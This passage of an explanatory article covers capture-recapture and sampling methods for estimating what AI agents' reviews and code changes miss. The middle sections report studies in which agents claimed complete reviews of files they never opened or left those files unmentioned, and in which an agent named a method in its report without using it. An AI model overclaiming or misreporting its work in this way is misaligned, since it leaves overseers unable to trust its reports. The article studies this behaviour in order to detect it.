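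A third text search would not help, but a different kind of search might. A programmer could make the function record where each call comes from and then run the program's tests. Suppose this reveals 30 calling places, 24 of which are among the 44 already found. Treating the merged text searches as one list and the record as the other gives an estimate of 44 × 30 / 24 = 55 calling places. The record also adds 6 new places. The estimate assumes that the tests are as likely to reach the places the text searches missed as the places those searches found. Both methods miss indirect calls from parts of the program that have no tests.

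An estimate may be unnecessary for direct calls. In many programming languages, a programmer can rename the function without changing the calls, and the compiler will report an error at each call it can't resolve. These errors give the programmer a nearly complete list of calls to check.

### Edits, summaries and reviewers who stop early

The searchers must examine the same version of the program, which requires a frozen copy because agents often keep editing while others review their work. Suppose the agent removes 9 of the 45 direct calls between the two searches and adds 9 elsewhere. About 8 of the 40 calls on the first searcher's list no longer exist. The second searcher finds 80% of the calls present, or 36, but only about 26 of these are on the first list. The estimate rises to about 55, although the program contained 45 direct calls during both searches.

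The searchers should also not read the agent's own summary first. Suppose it lists 30 of the 45 calls. Both searchers copy these, and each then finds a third of the other 15. They have 35 calls each, with about 32 in common and 38 altogether. The formula estimates a total of just over 38, so the search looks complete when 7 calls are missing. Removing the 30 copied calls and comparing only what each searcher found without the summary would correct this on average, but with five finds each, the estimate would depend mostly on chance.

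Another problem is that a reviewer may stop after finding a few defects. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues had a language model insert one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities into real source files and asked five models to name every type of vulnerability in each file. In C files, Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, named 94% of the types when there was one, 62% when there were three and 46%, or about four, when there were nine.

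Stopping early may not explain the whole decline. The model that inserted the vulnerabilities may have done a worse job when it had to add nine at once. Python was an exception, with Llama's rate rising from 51% with one vulnerability to 59% with nine. The tested models are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reviewers.

Xue found a related problem in newer models. The main experiment used 100 cases, each with three versions of a log containing zero, one or two rule violations. The models were told that there could be several defects. Adding the second violation made the models less likely to report the first in five of six comparisons, with a median drop of 27 percentage points, although only three of the drops were statistically significant. GLM-5 reported exactly one of the two violations in 76 of 100 cases.

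The other model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reported at least one defect in 98 of the 100 logs that had none, and only 15% of all its findings were correct. Its lists would be useless for capture-recapture until someone checked every entry.

Whether stopping early distorts the estimate depends on which defects the reviewers report. If two reviewers each report four of nine vulnerabilities at random, they share 1.8 on average, which gives an estimate of nine. If both report the four most obvious ones, the estimate is four. A reviewer who stops early has probably reported the obvious ones. A limit on the number of findings, such as the five per run in *HoF-Bench*, can have the same effect. Xue's results further complicate the estimate, because the usual models assume that the presence of one defect does not affect the chance of finding another.

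### When one list is empty

Zhang and colleagues also studied the automatic check on the ordering agent, which served a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, the check caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people had found. In a batch of 100, it marked no conversations as failed, although human review confirmed 23 defects.

The check included a language model judge, which flagged far more problems than the results suggest. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the order confirmation step. The scoring form had no heading for such problems, so the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The software that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores anyway, since its decisions were based only on crashes and a few fixed rules.

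The low catch rate therefore comes mostly from a fault in how the company connected the judge to the rest of the system, so it is poor evidence of what language models can notice. Comparisons between reviewers should use the reviewers' original notes instead of a final pass or fail.

When a reviewer's list is empty, Chapman's formula gives a misleading answer. If the other reviewer found n defects, the estimated total is (0 + 1) × (n + 1) / (0 + 1) − 1 = n. This equals the number already found, so no defects seem to remain, however many both reviewers missed.

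Calboreanu (2026), in *Context Engineering*, obtained this result for an article that Claude wrote and ChatGPT checked. ChatGPT found 12 errors, including a false citation. Calboreanu counted Claude as a reviewer who had found none of them, and the formula gave a total of 12. But Claude had not reviewed the article separately. It would presumably have corrected any error it noticed while writing, so an overlap of zero does not show how many errors remained.

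Calboreanu acknowledges that the uncertainty is extremely wide, yet a summary table lists the estimate as strong evidence that one round of checking is not enough. An estimated total of 12 problems, when 12 had already been found, would suggest the opposite. The table also puts the number found in the first round at 7, which contradicts the text. Later checks found more problems in the article, although revisions may have introduced some of them. In a related project, four successive audits produced 16, 3, 0 and 2 new findings, so one round without new findings was not a safe reason to stop.

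### Reports that hide unopened files

An agent may also claim to have checked things it never looked at. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five review tasks of 100 to 519 files each, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files. The eight commercial models could hold any of the sets in memory at once, so they did not need to skip files for lack of space.

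The log of each run showed which files the agent had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had received even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and did not mention the unopened files in another 27.5%.

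Agents missed 58.2% of the planted defects in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32.4% in runs where they opened every file. The two groups of runs had different mixes of tasks and models, so unopened files may not account for the whole difference. But when agents had received all the lines needed to recognise a defect, they reported it 83% of the time, compared with 2% otherwise.

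These rates do not apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files and scattered the evidence, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for that model.

In a further experiment with six of the models, the researchers either required agents to delegate part of the review to other agents or prohibited it. Agents that had to delegate reported 70% of the planted defects, compared with 50% for those that worked alone. But reports on incomplete reviews were misleading 94% of the time with delegation and 81% without it.

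Suppose a folder contains 40 defects, spread evenly over the files. Two agents each open 60% of the files and report five-sixths of the defects in them, close to the rate in the study. Each agent then lists 20 defects, but the overlap between their lists, and therefore the estimate, depends on which files they opened.

| Files the agents opened | Defects on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
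| Both opened the same 60% | 16.7 | 24 |
| Each opened a separate random 60% | 10 | 40 |
| One opened the first 60%, the other the last 60% | 5.6 | 72 |

Only the second estimate is right. The first makes the agents appear to have found nearly everything because it covers only the files they opened. Both agents could easily miss the same files if they follow the same index or start with the same folders. A reader could not tell this from the reports alone, especially if both agents claimed a complete review.

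Much of this problem can be solved without an estimate, by using the logs to list the files that neither agent opened and sending those for review. Capture-recapture is then useful only for the files that both agents opened. Software can also drop a file before it reaches the language model. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) found that six code-scanning tools had dropped the same file, five of them without reporting it, so an empty report could mean either that the code was clean or that the model never read it.

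An agent can open a file without checking it properly. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% received less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model one proof with a faulty step. The runs that approved it restated the step in its correct form, as if the model had recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given. If two agents do this with the same proof, both miss the error and their agreement makes the proof look sound.

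### An agent that named the method but did not use it

*Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) describes a task designed for capture-recapture. An agent had to estimate how many different high-value documents a collection of sources contained, while drawing only small samples. Its instructions were to use the overlap between samples.

The agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, drew about 30 documents from each source and judged how many were valuable. It named capture-recapture in its report but simply assumed that each source held about 100 documents. Three of the sources held 451, 463 and 1,498. The agent submitted a total of 108, with a range from 75 to 145, but the true number was 1,505.

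An automated critic that did not know the answer read the log and pointed out that the agent had never measured the overlap. In a new run with this advice, the agent drew 450 times from one source and got 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice. A version of Chao's estimator gave 391 + 336² / (2 × 51), or about 1,498 documents.

This estimate matches the size that Wang and colleagues give for the largest source. The exact match is partly luck, since the standard error is about 200, but the method also worked because the documents seem to have been about equally likely to turn up. If all 1,498 were equally likely, 450 draws should produce about 333 documents that appear once and 50 that appear twice, which is almost exactly what the agent obtained. In an inspection, the defects are rarely all equally likely to be found.

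The new estimate was 2,471, which was 64% too high, and its range of 2,129 to 2,813 did not include the true number. The three sources held only 2,412 documents, including duplicates and documents of little value. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from deciding which documents were valuable and distinct.

The example is one of 27 runs that improved, out of 51 runs of this task that received such advice; 21 got worse. Still, it suggests that anyone who receives a capture-recapture estimate from an agent should ask for the original lists and the number of shared items, then repeat the calculation. In the first run, the agent had downloaded the data needed to count the shared items but never counted them, so there was no calculation to repeat.

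### Four ways to find out what is missing

Besides comparing separate searches, someone can check each listed item, plant omissions, or check a random sample.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking each listed item | A complete list | Which items are missing | Anything absent from the list |
| Planting omissions | A copy of the work and realistic omissions | How often reviewers notice omissions of that kind | Omissions of other kinds |
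| Comparing separate searches | Separate lists from the same version | That many items remain, if similar searches overlap little | Items that no search can find |
| Checking a random sample | A list of places to sample and a reliable checker | A limit on how many places contain an omission | Rare omissions and any the checker doesn't recognise |

An organiser could plant omissions by undoing 20 of the agent's replacements in a copy of the program. If a reviewer notices 18 of the 20, the detection rate is about 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. As with any seeded defects, the result applies only to real omissions that are equally hard to find. Undoing only replacements of direct calls would not show whether the reviewer can find missed indirect calls.

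Smyth and colleagues took a precaution that would help here. Before the main experiment, they gave a model only the files relevant to each planted defect and confirmed that it reported the defect. They then removed the defect and confirmed that the model no longer reported it. If a reviewer later misses such a defect in the full set of files, that is unlikely to be because the defect was impossible to recognise.

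A random sample has the advantage that its result does not depend on how the agents searched. Chang and Zhang mention that in legal document searches, a random sample of the documents the search left out is called an elusion test. Suppose a checker examines 100 randomly chosen files out of 1,000 and finds no omissions. If 3% of the files contained an omission, a sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The checker can therefore be 95% confident only that no more than about 3% of the files, or 30 in 1,000, contain an omission. To lower that limit to 1%, the checker would have to examine about 260 files and find no omissions.

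These limits assume the checker notices every omission in the files it examines. In Smyth and colleagues' study, even the agents that opened every file missed about a third of the planted defects. If the checker missed the same share of omissions, the limit after a clean sample of 100 files would rise from 30 to about 45 of the 1,000 files.

A sample can also miss something rare but important. If the 10 indirect calls are in 10 different files, a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 files will miss all of them about 35% of the time. As with rules missing from a document, nobody can sample a file that the agent never created.

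### A procedure

Someone who has to accept an agent's work can combine these methods, starting with those that need the fewest assumptions. Each step supports a different claim about the work.

1. Freeze a copy of the work and write down what counts as an omission. If there is a list of requirements, check every item. This supports a statement such as "The agent has met 104 of the 107 listed requirements, and these three are missing."

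2. Use the log to compare what the agent opened with what it had to examine. The result might be "The agent never opened these 37 files." Send those files for review before estimating anything.

3. If the task concerns a definite set without a list, have at least two searchers look for its members separately. They should use different methods and not see the agent's summary. In the example of the outdated function, the text searches and the record of calls together support the statement "At least 50 places call the function." Comparing these places with the agent's changes shows which ones it left out.

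4. Match the lists and calculate the estimate, with an interval. In the same example, one could say "If the searches were independent and could detect every kind of call, about 5 more places remain." If similar searches overlap little, one can say more firmly that many items are still missing. A large overlap does not justify saying that the work is complete.

5. Plant omissions in another copy to test the reviewers. This supports "The reviewers noticed 18 of 20 omissions of this kind", but no claim about other kinds.

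6. Have someone with the necessary knowledge check a random sample. If 100 of 1,000 files are clean, the statement is "With 95% confidence, no more than about 3% of the files contain an omission that this checker would recognise."

7. For requirements that nobody has written down, ask the people who will use the result. The library's staff may say that they also need a rule for lost books. That adds an item to the list for the first step, but gives no basis for estimating how many other needs nobody has mentioned.
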